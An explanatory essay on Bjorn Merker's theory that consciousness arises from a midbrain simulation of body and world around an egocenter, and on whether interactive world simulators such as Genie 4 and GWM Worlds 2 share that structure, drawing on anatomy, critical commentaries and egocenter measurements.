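# Merker's theory of consciousness and world simulators that choose no actions

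## What Merker's theory and interactive world simulators are

The Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker proposes that conscious experience depends on a simulation that the brain runs of its own body and surroundings. Merker (2007) argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* that this simulation helps an animal decide what to do next, and that its core lies in the upper brainstem. The upper brainstem is far older than the cortex, to which most researchers attribute consciousness.

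Interactive world simulators are a very recent kind of AI system that generates video of a world step by step as a user moves through it, often from a first-person viewpoint. Developers build them for entertainment, robotics and training other AI systems, and consciousness plays no part in the design. Yet the video looks a good deal like what Merker describes, a world spread out around a point of view, sometimes with a pair of hands in the foreground.

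### The kind of consciousness at issue

Merker uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, which is having any experience at all, such as seeing or feeling, whether or not one reflects on it. A vague feeling or a half-formed impulse to move counts. He illustrates this with a "scale of sentience" from Indian tradition, which rises in four steps from the bare registering of "This" to "So this is I who am affected by this which is so." Even the lowest step counts as conscious. Merker regards the self-awareness at the top as a luxury that only certain big-brained species have, and only occasionally.

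Merker asks what arrangement makes any experience possible, and leaves aside what makes human thought sophisticated. His opening example is a box jellyfish. Four semi-independent pacemakers in its nerve net let it steer towards or away from things, but Merker sees no reason to suppose that it feels anything as it does so. In his view, the nerve net lacks particular connections between particular functions, and adding more nerve cells of the same sort would not supply them. He thinks a small brain with the right connections would have experience, however meagre. By that standard, the size of a computer model and the realism of its output do not on their own count towards its having experience.

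### The theory in brief

An animal has several needs at once but can usually do only one thing at a time, and the locations of food, shelter and danger around it keep changing, so it must constantly decide what to do next. Merker claims that the vertebrate brain solves this problem by running a spatial simulation. The simulation places a model of the body inside a model of the world, with both in one coordinate system around a single origin, and the animal's needs bias the choice towards one target and one action. He calls this simulation the reality space and holds that its contents are what we experience. In his view, the street we see and the hands we feel are part of the simulation, and the physical street and hands are outside consciousness altogether.

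The egocenter is the origin of the coordinates, the point from which we experience everything but which we never experience itself. The nested format is the arrangement of a simulated body inside a simulated world, around an egocenter, in shared coordinates. Target selection means choosing which object or place to direct behaviour toward next, and action selection means choosing which of several possible actions the body performs. Merker calls the three-way interface through which targets, actions and needs constrain one another the selection triangle.

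Merker emphasizes the viewpoint because he thinks it nearly defines the conscious state. Merker (2013) wrote that any theory of consciousness has to explain what puts us in a first-person relation to our experience. An arrangement with a built-in point of origin is at least the right kind of answer, unlike a list of the brain areas that become active when someone sees a face. This is one reason a machine that generates first-person worlds is an interesting case.

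### A short guide to the anatomy

The brainstem continues the spinal cord up into the skull, and the midbrain is its uppermost part. The superior colliculus, called the tectum in vertebrates such as frogs and fish, is a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain. It combines stacked maps of what the animal sees, hears and touches, and helps choose where to look. Its output drives orienting, the turning of eyes, head or body so that the senses point at a target.

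The hypothalamus sits just in front of the midbrain, at the base of the brain, and regulates motivated behaviour such as feeding, defence, sex and parental care. The basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the cerebral hemispheres, help select actions and send signals to the colliculus through a midbrain structure called the substantia nigra. The cerebral cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, covers these structures and supports language, abstract thought and detailed perception. It makes up around 75 percent of the mass of a human brain, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*

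Merker puts the basic simulation in the midbrain and the region just in front of it. He presents his theory as an update of a 1954 proposal by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who held that the brain completes its highest integration in the upper brainstem, below the cortex. The cortex still has a role in both versions. "Everything that makes our world rich is a gift of the cortex," Merker told Scientific American. He argues that cortical activity enters awareness chiefly by reaching the older system underneath, and that this older system could sustain some simple experience without the cortex.

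### Interactive world simulators

An interactive world simulator is a trained model that generates video step by step in response to a user's commands. At each step, it uses the earlier frames and the latest command to produce the next frames, then adds these to the earlier ones for the following step. Such simulators are a kind of world model, which Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) defines as an AI system that has an internal representation of an environment and uses it to simulate future events there. Some other world models don't output images.

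This differs from an ordinary video game, where programmers write the rules of motion and an engine tracks every wall and object. Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a question-and-answer piece for lay readers, gives the example of a ball that rolls when the player bumps into it, though no game engine is running. The model has learned from its training what usually happens to balls. It has learned the effects of the controls in the same way. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Genie learns how a world changes depending on actions, with buttons for left, right and forward.

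A 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized the idea of a world model trained on images. Simulators that anyone could try arrived much later, and at first they retained little of what had left the player's view. Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that Decart and Etched released in late 2024, based each frame on the previous one. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Genie 2* that an Oasis player who looked at the sky or the ground would find a new world afterwards. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2 that December, and it could retain some of what had gone out of view.

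Google DeepMind and Runway make the best-known systems open to the public or on public show in late 2026. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a model that a user can navigate in real time at 24 frames per second and 720p, with worlds that stay consistent for a few minutes. Only selected testers had access when it was announced on 5 August 2025. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) opened a prototype to American subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, on 29 January 2026.

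The video-generation company Runway released GWM-1 on 11 December 2025, including a variant for explorable environments called GWM Worlds. Its successor, GWM Worlds 2, followed on 3 September 2026. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a research preview with the same frame rate and resolution as Genie 3, plus sound. The user moves the camera and types actions for any character or for the whole scene, such as a sword slash or a flood. Sessions have no preset length.

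Genie 4 is the newest of them. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced it on 27 October 2026, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. It adds sound and more realistic human movement, and users can change the world during a session by describing new events, characters or weather. Sessions are not longer than before. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, they are limited to around a minute of continuous interaction, and objects and visual details can drift over time.

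### A left turn

Suppose a player is using one of these systems to explore a city avenue at eye level. When the player presses "turn left", the shopfronts slide off to the right and a side street comes into view, with its own parked cars and pavement, just as it would for someone turning their head. The player may have turned out of curiosity or boredom, or to check that the key worked. The generator received the same command in each case and had no desire of its own to turn.

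On Merker's account, when a thirsty person on a real avenue turns left towards a drinking fountain, the turn results from a single simulation that combines the thirst, the direction of the fountain and the position of the body. The purpose of the simulated street is to help choose the turn. The generator instead produces a street in response to a turn that somebody else has already chosen.

The newest systems fit this description a little less well, because they include models that plan. In Genie 4, Google's Gemini language models interpret the user's prompts and plan events inside the changing world. Google DeepMind also describes a robotics experiment in which one of these models, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation is running. But the plan carries out somebody's request, and it reaches the frame generator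 as one more input. The command to turn could also come from an artificial agent instead of a person. The policy, which maps the agent's situation to an action, would then belong to the agent, and the simulator would still supply the street.

Whether a simulator in any sense has what Merker says consciousness consists of depends on the answers to three questions that are easy to confuse.

One question, about format, is whether the system contains a simulated body inside a simulated world, both arranged around an egocenter in one coordinate system. A convincing first-person picture cannot settle this, because footage from a camera on a skier's helmet is also first-person and contains no model of a skier. Answering the question requires examining what the generator computes and keeps track of between frames.

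In Merker's theory, the function of this format is to bring needs, possible actions and targets together in time to decide what to do. A system could have every part of the format and never use it for that purpose. Another system could choose its actions well by some other means, without a simulated world.

A simulator that matched Merker's description perfectly would give us reason to think that something was being experienced only if his theory is right about brains and also applies to software. Merker describes a neural simulation and does not discuss whether the same arrangement in software would produce experience.

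How the answers to the first two questions matter depends on how one reads the theory. Merker writes that the way the simulation "is structured constitutes a conscious mode of function". Readers who emphasize "structured" will think the format could be enough for consciousness, while those who emphasize "function" will want evidence that the format is in use.

Most of the field leans towards the view that consciousness depends on the cortex. The philosopher Matthias Michel told Scientific American that even the experience of a dim light would need something like a cortex. Part of his case is that much behaviour happens without experience. In blindsight, for instance, people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they insist they cannot see, so the responsiveness of an animal or child without a cortex may not show that they feel anything. In *Consciousness without a cortex, but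 what kind of consciousness is this?*, a commentary on Merker's article, Coenen (2007) agreed that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but questioned whether that amounts to phenomenal consciousness.

Both objections accept that the brainstem is necessary, but treat it as something like a power supply that sustains consciousness elsewhere in the brain. Closer to Truth's *Merker's Midbrain-Centered Reality Space*, a summary of the theory, concludes that Merker's evidence does not show whether that reading or his own is correct. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who leans towards a cortical explanation, thinks neither side has enough evidence yet. Better evidence may come from focused ultrasound, which can stimulate deep brain structures through the skull. Michel has said he would be shaken if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage felt it again while researchers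 stimulated the brain below the cortex.

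## What the simulated world does in the vertebrate midbrain

Merker looks for the origin of consciousness in what an animal gains from it. He sees no reason why nervous systems much more complicated than a jellyfish's could not do all their work without experience. Since ours evidently does not, he infers that consciousness has a function, which he looks for among the problems of an animal that moves about with several needs and only one body. The inference is not certain, because experience could be a by-product of some useful arrangement and have no use of its own. But it explains why he starts with a problem and then asks what kind of brain mechanism would solve it.

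### Moving eyes and a steady world

Merker's earlier paper, *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), describes how movement interferes with the senses. When an animal turns its head to the left, the image of its surroundings slides to the right across its field of view. The image would slide the same way if the animal kept still and its surroundings turned. Movement therefore corrupts the signals an animal needs to guide its movement, and the corruption is worst when the animal is chasing or fleeing and most needs those signals to be accurate.

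Vertebrates have a reflex that partly compensates for head movement. As the head turns, signals from the balance organs of the inner ear turn the eyes the opposite way, which holds the image still. The eyes then flick quickly to a new position, and the image blurs only during these flicks. But because the eyes swivel in their sockets, a given spot on the retina doesn't correspond to a fixed direction from the head. Light from a mouse may fall on the centre of the retina while the mouse is well to the left of the animal's nose. The ears locate the mouse's rustling relative to the head, and the skin registers touch relative to the body. Before the animal can connect the rustle with the mouse it sees, its brain has to convert these directions into a common form.

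We are not aware of this conversion. As we look around a room, the room seems to stay still. Merker describes consciousness as giving us a "stable arena for our actions", and he treats what it leaves out as a clue to its function. It omits both the corrections for movement that make the arena stable and the thousands of muscle movements with which we act there. It includes roughly what an animal would need to know to make a decision, such as where things are and where its own body is. Merker concludes that consciousness arose to solve problems in the "logistics of decision making" for mobile animals with centralized brains, and that it must therefore be ancient. The commentary *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots* explored what his idea would imply for artificial agents as well as animals.

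Steadiness alone is weak evidence of experience, since a video camera can correct for a shaky hand. The argument also has to connect the steady world to an animal's wants, and Merker does this through eye movements. An animal that can glance around samples its surroundings with little effort, without moving its whole body, but the glances are useful only if they go to things that matter to it at the time. A thirsty animal should look for water. The control of the eyes therefore has to connect with hunger, thirst and fear, and the 2007 article is about this connection.

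### Needs, targets and the body between them

An animal's needs often call for incompatible behaviour, and time spent on one need cannot be spent on another. Ethologists, who study the natural behaviour of animals, treat this as a scheduling problem. Roboticists adopted the problem from them and call it "action selection".

Ranking the needs is not enough to choose a target, because an animal can satisfy a need only where there is an opportunity to do so, and it must move its body to get there. Merker describes an action as a series of bodily positions and postures over time, and some series take much less effort than others from where the animal is. The best target therefore depends on the animal's posture, position, direction of movement and remaining energy, as well as on its needs.

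As a made-up example of this dependence, suppose that satisfying an animal's thirst is worth 6 units and satisfying its hunger is worth 5. Food lies 2 metres ahead and water 8 metres behind. Each metre travelled subtracts 0.5 units, and turning round subtracts 1. If the animal ranks its needs first and then looks for a way to meet the top one, it goes for water and gains 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 unit. If it weighs need, target and movement together, it goes for food and gains 5 − 1 = 4 units.

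Small changes to the example show that all three factors matter:

| Situation | Net value of food | Net value of water | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 2 m ahead, water 8 m behind | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 | Food |
| The same places, but thirst has risen to 10 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | Water |
| Food 4 m ahead, water 6 m behind | 5 − 2 = 3 | 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 | Food |
| Food 4 m behind, water 6 m ahead | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 3 = 3 | Water |

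The needs and distances are the same in the last two rows, but the animal faces the other way, and this changes which choice is better. Ranking needs first fails in the first row, and always going to the nearest useful thing would fail in the second.

Merker accepts that a brain could settle needs, targets and actions separately and still produce workable behaviour. But he claims that a brain that settles them together, in a selection triangle, is more efficient.

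### From a common currency to a common space

To trade hunger against thirst, an animal needs a scale for comparing them. The ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in 1975 that different motives must be convertible into a "common currency" somewhere in the system. Merker extends the idea from competing motives to all three corners of the triangle.

The illustration made this look easy by supplying the distances and putting everything in the same units. A real brain has to work out the positions of its body and of things in the world from indirect signals. These signals also come in very different forms, though Merker thinks the differences among sight, hearing and touch are mild compared with the difference between any of them and the arrangement of joints and muscles that the brain has to control. Needs differ in kind as well as in urgency. The brain has to combine all this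 quickly enough to act on it, while the animal's own movements keep disturbing the signals.

Merker's reality space has to solve this problem. He also calls it a "neural analog reality simulation", where "analog" means that positions in the model stand for positions in the world, as they do on a map. The simulated world is steady because the brain has already removed the effects of movement from it. Once the brain has placed the animal's body and the water in the same space, the water's direction relative to the body also gives the turn the animal must make to face it.

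The step from joint decisions to a spatial simulation is weaker than the steps before it. The choices in the table above require only a little arithmetic, and a system that got the same numbers another way could make the same choices without a simulated world. Merker acknowledges a version of this gap, writing that the argument supports a centralized system for such decisions but does not determine the details of the interface at its centre. A shared space would be efficient, but showing that vertebrates use one requires evidence from their brains.

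### Where targets, needs and actions meet

Merker assigns target selection to the superior colliculus, and he describes its stacked maps of the spatial senses as unique in the brain. Every sense that a species uses for rapid orienting seems to be represented there. These include sight, hearing, touch and pain, and in some species infrared, electric and magnetic senses or echolocation. The colliculus also receives extensive input from the cortex, including fibres from some 17 visual areas in cats.

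According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, the upper layers of the colliculus receive visual signals from the retina and the visual cortex, while the deep layers combine signals from several senses, receive inputs from almost the whole brain and send signals to the brainstem centres for movement. *Seeing without a Scene* gives an everyday example of the competition that the colliculus helps settle. A driver who plans to turn right is about to look right when a car runs a red light on the left, and the driver looks left instead because the threat takes priority.

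Merker argues that the colliculus helps make such choices rather than merely carrying out decisions made elsewhere. Its inputs are too varied for any one to dictate the outcome, and it has elaborate internal circuits that excite and inhibit one another. Later work mostly supports him on this. *Saccade learning with concurrent cortical and subcortical basal ganglia loops*, a modelling paper on rapid eye movements, points to accumulating evidence that the colliculus can select targets on its own. *No one knows what attention is* cites experiments in which it also had a causal role in selecting targets for reaching with the hand. But the same paper warns against assuming that the colliculus is the only map that integrates information for selecting targets, or that all the available information reaches it. This is a problem for Merker, whose theory needs one place where everything relevant comes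 together. Evidence that the colliculus can select targets does not establish that it is that place.

In Merker's account, information about needs comes from the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray. The periaqueductal gray surrounds the narrow fluid channel in the midbrain, directly beneath the deep layers of the colliculus, and has two-way connections with them. It takes part in defence, aggression, sex, vocal calls and responses to pain. Its cells form long columns that correspond to broad situations, such as escapable and inescapable pain. When surgeons stimulate it electrically in conscious people, it produces powerful emotional reactions. The hypothalamus sends signals to the middle and deep layers of the colliculus both directly and through the periaqueductal gray.

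Information about actions comes from the basal ganglia, through fibres that start in the substantia nigra and end in the middle layers of the colliculus. There the fibres interlock with a lattice of small compartments that organizes the colliculus's inputs and outputs.

All three kinds of signal arrive within a few layers of tissue, and Merker proposes that this tissue is the three-way interface. The connections are well documented, but they show only that the interface could be there. The same wiring would suit a simpler arrangement in which hunger or fear strengthened or weakened particular orienting reflexes, with no model of a body in a world. Distinguishing the interface from this simpler arrangement would require evidence about what the cells represent as well as what they connect to.

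Merker imagines the earliest simulated world as a flat map of directions, in which a possible target is just a spot of motion against featureless noise. Later additions came from brain regions further forward. A frog, for example, can step around a barrier while catching prey only because its tectum receives signals from the brain area just in front of the tectum. In mammals, the cortex adds a three-dimensional world of solid objects. Merker thinks the purpose of the simulation stayed the same as its contents became richer.

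### The bottleneck between forebrain and muscles

Merker places such an important function in the midbrain, a small and old part of the brain, rather than in the cortex, partly because of how the brain is wired. The motor neurons, whose fibres leave the brain and spinal cord to drive the muscles, all lie at the level of the midbrain or below. The forebrain can therefore influence behaviour only through the narrow junction where the midbrain meets the region in front of it.

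The figures in Merker's *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013) illustrate the compression. The human neocortex, which is most of the cerebral cortex, has about 20 billion neurons and affects behaviour through roughly 100,000 motor neurons, or one for every 200,000 neocortical neurons. Every cortical area, including those outside the motor areas, sends fibres to structures below the cortex from large cells in the fifth of its six layers. These cells sample activity across the other layers, and Merker interprets their output as a summary of the results of processing in their patch of cortex.

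Merker regards the bottleneck as useful. The cerebral hemispheres process many things in parallel, while a body can usually do only one thing at a time. Something has to turn that parallel processing into one action at a time, and a narrow passage full of structures that integrate behaviour is a good place to do it. He adds that very early ancestors of vertebrates had counterparts of the midbrain and the region just in front of it, but no cerebral hemispheres. When the hemispheres appeared and expanded, they could send their results to machinery that already existed, so no new control centre had to evolve above it.

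The cortex could decide what to do and send only the result through the bottleneck, so the bottleneck alone does not establish where decisions happen. In a commentary printed with the 2007 article, Francisco Barceló and Robert Knight placed the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, at the top of the hierarchy for cognitive control. Merker agreed that it strongly influences the midbrain but denied that it always makes the final decision. He imagined an insect stinging a monkey as it reaches out to answer in a visual experiment. The monkey pulls back its hand and starts to defend itself, and some of this may happen before signals have finished travelling through the prefrontal cortex. The cortex then works out what the event meant. The example makes it plausible that older structures can override newer ones in an emergency, but we can infer less from it about an unhurried choice between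 food and water.

Merker's 2013 paper also considers whether a small structure could hold a whole experienced world. He cites a calculation that about 164,000 picture elements are enough to render everything one human eye sees, in black and white, at the full sharpness of human vision. The number is low because vision is sharp only near the centre. Merker roughly extrapolates that a few million neurons could represent the contents of all the senses together, and several structures below the cortex have that many. He suggests that the cortex keeps many possibilities open as probabilities, while a structure below it settles on one running estimate, the "global best estimate", of the animal's sensory, bodily and motivational circumstances. This estimate takes up much less room than the possibilities behind it.

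Merker treats turning the gaze as the system's main output, because looking comes before most other actions. Someone reaching for a cup looks at it first, and the hand closely follows the gaze. Choosing where to look therefore often means choosing what to do next.

By 2013 Merker had moved the proposed site of the finished estimate in humans to the dorsal pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that receives signals from both the cortex and the colliculus. The colliculus remained at the base of the system for controlling gaze. So Merker thinks the arrangement began in the midbrain, but he does not claim that the midbrain contains all of adult human experience. The move also means that the detailed anatomy he proposed in 2007 is less settled than the function he assigned to it.

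### When a bodily state becomes conscious

If the simulation exists to help decide what to do next, information should enter it when it becomes relevant to that decision. Merker's main example is breathing. The brain constantly adjusts breathing to keep blood oxygen and carbon dioxide within normal limits, usually without our noticing. When the levels go far out of range, we feel suffocation and panic.

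His explanation is that ordinary adjustments concern only the breathing muscles, so an automatic circuit can handle them, whereas extreme levels suggest that the animal may have to change its surroundings or its position in them. It may need to remove an obstruction from its airway, or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide, which requires knowing where the exit is and which movements would reach it. Respiration now depends on choosing targets and actions, which it ordinarily does not, and a powerful feeling brings it into the competition.

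Hunger and thirst fit the same pattern, with a need, a thing to find and a way to get it. Even vague intestinal distress may stop an animal from eating more of whatever caused it. Pain is the clearest case for Merker because it combines great urgency with a location on the body and often an immediate defensive movement. None of these feelings requires sophisticated thought, which supports his view that consciousness could have become useful long before intelligence did, especially when a moment's hesitation is harmful.

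The breathing example persuasively explains why the feeling is useful, but it leaves open where the feeling arises. A theory that puts consciousness in the cortex could explain the same facts if an alarm in the brainstem reaches the cortex when blood gases become dangerous. A wider survey would test the rule better. Ezequiel Morsella and John Bargh offered similar examples in their commentary, where they also tried to separate processes that enter consciousness from those that do not, and Merker suggested compiling a systematic inventory of both. Pain that no action relieves would be a hard case for the rule. Merker could answer that such pain still affects what an animal should do, for instance by making it rest, but if almost any influence on behaviour counts, the rule excludes very little.

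### A simulation of the present

Merker's simulation represents how things are now. In a note to the 2007 article, he writes that its purpose is to "veridically reflect states of the world, the body, and needs". He rules out what the word "simulation" usually suggests, which is trying something out before doing it, as a chess player does with a move. Imagining alternative courses of action, daydreaming and having private thoughts are separate abilities that depend on further brain structures and presuppose the basic simulation.

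In the earlier illustration, the thirsty animal's simulation would contain its body in its current posture, the food ahead, and the direction and distance of the water behind. It would not have to contain a preview of the animal walking to the water. Merker proposes that these elements can compete with and constrain one another within the present scene, as the driver's intended glance to the right competed with the car on the left.

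The simulation is supposed to match the animal's actual situation, but it can still be wrong because the brain knows that situation only indirectly. An animal whose simulation is badly wrong may walk into a tree. A program that generates what would happen after a hypothetical command is a simulator in the ordinary sense, but that does not show that it has the kind of simulation Merker describes.

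### A bias on decisions that could happen without it

Tony Prescott and Mark Humphries, who build computer and robot models of the brain's control systems, argued in their commentary that Merker had put the wrong structures in charge, because the basal ganglia dominate the colliculus. The substantia nigra continuously inhibits the colliculus, blocking its orienting movements until the input side of the basal ganglia receives enough excitation from the cortex and elsewhere. This control lets an animal ignore a bright but uninteresting flash and turn towards something faint that matters. Without it, they wrote, the colliculus would turn the animal towards any sufficiently strong and localized stimulus. In their view, the colliculus is one of many systems competing to control the body, and the basal ganglia select among them.

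Prescott and Humphries also objected to the role that Merker gave the zona incerta, a thin region beneath the thalamus. Merker counted connections between it and about 50 other structures, and suggested that it might settle competitions among them. Prescott and Humphries pointed out that its structure varies greatly from part to part, whereas the basal ganglia repeat much the same circuit throughout, as one might expect of a general selection mechanism. They proposed another candidate, the core of the reticular formation in the hindbrain, where clusters of cells may each represent a component of an action.

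Merker replied that they had misread the triangle. The basal ganglia were already its action corner, and he had never meant the zona incerta to replace them. More importantly, he had introduced the triangle as a mechanism of consciousness, not of action selection. The triangle combines the result of action selection with targets and needs, and returns what he calls a "final optimizing bias" to the control of behaviour. Action selection could, and perhaps would, continue without this bias, but the animal's orienting would serve its needs less efficiently. He says the size of this loss is unknown.

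In the illustration, the animal's action selection might already lean towards walking to the water, because thirst is its greatest need. The triangle would add a push towards the food, which is close and straight ahead. If the push were strong enough, the animal would gain 4 units instead of 1. Without the push, it would still walk competently to the water and drink.

Merker is less definite about what the bias consists of. He suggests that the interaction defines a single location in the shared space at each moment, and that this location amounts to the animal's prevailing concern. On this account, the zona incerta might help choose among candidates for that location. He acknowledges that a more exact description would need a formal model, which he did not have.

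Merker caused some of the confusion himself, as he partly conceded. In the original article, he described the simulation as determining "what to do next" and called target selection the final event in that decision, which makes it sound as if the simulation settles behaviour. In his reply, he claimed much less for it. This weaker claim also makes the theory harder to test by watching behaviour, because an animal that gets about perfectly well might lack the simulation and merely waste effort.

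Merker doubted that any one structure has to dominate, and more recent anatomy supports that doubt. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes loops that run from the colliculus through the thalamus to the basal ganglia and back to the colliculus. It also identifies the periaqueductal gray as a likely source of escape signals to the basal ganglia. Needs, targets and actions therefore seem to influence one another at several points, some of them outside the region where Merker placed their interface.

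R. Allen Gardner, a psychologist who liked the theory, raised a more practical difficulty. His inexpensive robot vacuum cleaner had no consciousness, yet it backed away from obstacles, followed walls, cleaned dirty patches more thoroughly and looked for its charging station when the battery ran low. Gardner compared Merker's scheme with Rodney Brooks's robots, whose layers of control each connect sensing with action, and suggested that designers could keep adding abilities in this way. He also noted that animals rarely have the time or information to find the best choice, and often do well enough with quick rules of thumb.

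Merker replied that by "optimize" he meant making savings, and that he did not claim animals reach a mathematical optimum. His theory resembles Brooks's approach but differs from it on the point that matters most to the theory. Two of Brooks's design principles were "little sensor fusion" and "no central models", while the colliculus of every vertebrate fuses the senses on a large scale, and Merker's simulation is a central model. Merker still wanted the advantages of layers, since the lower ones can keep working when a higher one fails. He therefore put the model at the highest level of control and had it bias the layers below instead of commanding them.

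The vacuum cleaner is therefore not a counterexample, because Merker's reply allows for a machine that manages something like a need, a few possible actions and some targets without a shared model of its body and surroundings. He has to show that a machine or animal with such a model would do better for the same amount of computing. Builders could test this directly by giving two robots equal resources and only one of them the model, but Merker relies on argument and anatomy and offers no such comparison.

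## How human vision places a body in a world around a viewpoint

Merker draws evidence from how the world looks to us, as well as from anatomy and the needs of animals. If we experience the contents of the brain's model, anyone can learn about its layout by attending to their own experience. Merker thinks theorists have made surprisingly little use of this evidence. He concentrates on vision, where a point of view is easiest to measure, and tries to explain the layout of what we see by the brain's task of turning the eyes and head.

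### Why the origin is in the head

Merker puts the egocenter inside the simulated head because a gaze shift is mostly a rotation. The eyes turn in their sockets and the head turns on the neck, but neither moves far. This makes a point near those pivots a convenient place to measure directions from. The angle measured there between an animal's line of sight and an object is the angle its gaze has to turn to reach the object, however far away the object is.

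An origin elsewhere in the body would lose this advantage. Suppose one lamp is 1 metre straight ahead of the nose and another is 5 metres ahead. With the origin in the head, both lamps lie at 0°, and someone already looking straight ahead needs no turn to face either. If the brain instead measured directions from the right shoulder, 20 cm to the side of the head's midline, the nearer lamp would lie 11° left of straight ahead and the farther one only 2°. The brain would then have to know each lamp's distance to work out that no turn is needed.

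The simplification is only a first approximation, as Merker acknowledges, because the two eyes and the neck have separate pivots. Someone whose eyes are 6 cm apart must turn each eye inwards by about 7° to look at something 25 cm in front of the nose, but by only a third of a degree for something 5 metres away. Merker supports the simplification with evidence from how the brainstem controls movement. Eye and head movements need very different muscles, yet they share an intermediate stage of control that treats horizontal and vertical angles separately.

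Two coordinate systems can share an origin but have axes that point in different directions. A ship's compass travels with the ship, but its needle keeps pointing north when the ship turns. Merker thinks the brainstem's coordinates turn with the eyes, whereas the world we experience stays still when we look around. The brain therefore has to convert one into the other.

### A glance at a cup

For horizontal movements, an object's direction relative to the head is its angle from the line of sight plus the angle of the eyes in the head, as *Visual direction near occluders* (1999) sets out. Ba adds, in a thesis on visual direction, that judging direction relative to the torso also requires the position of the head on the torso.

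Suppose a man is sitting with his head straight and his eyes turned 10° to the right. He notices a cup whose image falls on the part of the retina that corresponds to 30° right of his line of sight. The cup is therefore 40° to the right of his body, and he has to turn his gaze by another 30° to look at it. He can do this with his eyes alone or with his eyes and head together:

| Moment | Cup from line of sight | Eyes in head | Head on body | Cup from body |
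|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gaze shift | 30° | 10° | 0° | 40° |
| After turning the eyes only | 0° | 40° | 0° | 40° |
| After turning eyes and head | 0° | 15° | 25° | 40° |

The image of the cup has moved 30° across the retina, but the cup is still at 40° in the stabilised world. A brain that relied on the retina alone would place the cup at 30° and then at 0°, as if it had jumped.

If the man now swivels his chair 40° to the right, the cup is straight in front of his body. To keep perceiving the cup in the same place in the room, his brain must also account for the chair's turn, so it needs a record of how his body is oriented in the room as well as where the cup is.

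Merker illustrates the arrangement with a head at the centre of a panorama of Cardiff Castle. When the head turns, the image of the castle sweeps across the eyes, but the person experiences the head as moving and the castle as stationary. The brain's model covers the whole panorama, including the part behind the head, and the brain has to keep this unseen part aligned with the real surroundings. Merker presumes it does so with copies of its commands to the eye muscles and with signals from the balance organs.

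### Measuring the viewpoint

The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering developed a simple way to locate the egocenter. A person looks at a marked point and lines up pins along the line of sight to it, then does the same for several other points. The experimenter extends the lines backwards to find where they cross inside the head. WebExhibits' *The Psychology of Egocenters* describes a home version, in which a friend stands in several places and, from each, adjusts a stick until it seems to point straight at you.

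According to Merker, the lines meet at a single point, even though we have two eyes. The point is in the midline of the head, about 4 to 5 cm behind the bridge of the nose. Merker measured his own egocenter this way and marked it on a scan of a human head.

The depth is much less certain than Merker suggests. Barbeito and Ono (1979), in *Four methods of locating the egocenter*, tested 14 people with four procedures, which they named after the researchers who introduced them. They measured depth from the front surface of the eyes:

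| Method | What participants did | Average location | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and Templeton | Lined up a near and a far rod so that they pointed "at themselves" | 1.2 cm behind | 1.2 cm |
| Funaishi | Pointed towards a target with a hidden hand | 2.7 cm behind | 4.1 cm |
| Roelofs | Looked at the meeting point of two lines and pointed to an illusory third line | 1.0 cm in front | 2.4 cm |
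| Fry | Looked at a far object and pointed to the double images of a nearer one | 15.1 cm behind | 8.0 cm |

Only Fry's method gave an average that differed reliably from the others. Each method gave consistent results when participants returned a week later, but only Howard and Templeton's method predicted participants' answers in all three tests of visual direction. Barbeito and Ono attribute its success to precision, because it is the only one of the four that does not involve pointing by hand.

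The best of these methods therefore puts the egocenter about as deep as the centres around which the eyes rotate, a little over 1 cm behind the front of the eyes. But Merker says that it lies deeper than the midpoint between those centres. Measuring from the bridge of the nose instead of the eyes probably explains only part of the difference. Barbeito and Ono also warn against comparing averages from different experiments. An earlier study with Roelofs's method put the egocenter 17 cm behind the front of the eyes.

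Shifting the origin by a few centimetres would make little difference to the control of gaze. Moving it 3 cm deeper into the head, for example, would change the calculated direction of an object 1 metre away and 40° to the right by about 1°. Merker's explanation requires an origin near the pivots of the eyes and head, and most of these measurements are compatible with that.

It would be more serious for Merker if visual directions had no single origin. *Binocular visual direction* tested the usual rules, which treat everything as if it were seen from a single "cyclopean" eye in the middle of the head. Participants aligned lines within patterns of dots that appeared to lie at different depths. The rules worked when both eyes could see both lines, or when the same eye saw both, but they were not sufficient for other combinations. So a single origin describes ordinary viewing well but is not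 an exact law of vision. Merker himself writes of "an approximation to a single point".

Merker extends the claim to the other senses. We feel a light touch in the fingertip, but even in complete darkness we experience it from about where we would see the finger from. Researchers have applied Howard and Templeton's approach to sounds and to the felt position of the limbs, according to *Self-Regulation of Seat of Attention Into Various Attentional Stances*. The same paper reports that when people are asked where their self is, some choose the region of the heart, or the head and upper torso together, instead of the head alone. These answers may reflect how people think of themselves more than where they perceive things from. But Merker says his account agrees with a study in which children and adults placed the self near the eyes, so the answers that fit his account less well deserve the same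 weight.

### The missing face

We seem to look out through one large opening in the front of the head, even though bone and other opaque tissue surround the place where Merker locates the egocenter, the point from which we seem to look. The physicist Ernst Mach drew the view from his left eye, with the edge of his eyebrow above the scene, his moustache below it and the side of his nose to the right. With both eyes open, these edges usually disappear and leave an oval frame.

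No physical head has such an opening. Merker concludes that the head from which we seem to look out is simulated, part of the brain's model, and that its visual version lacks the upper face. Touch has no such gap, so someone who runs a finger across their eyebrows feels a continuous forehead where they seem to be looking out.

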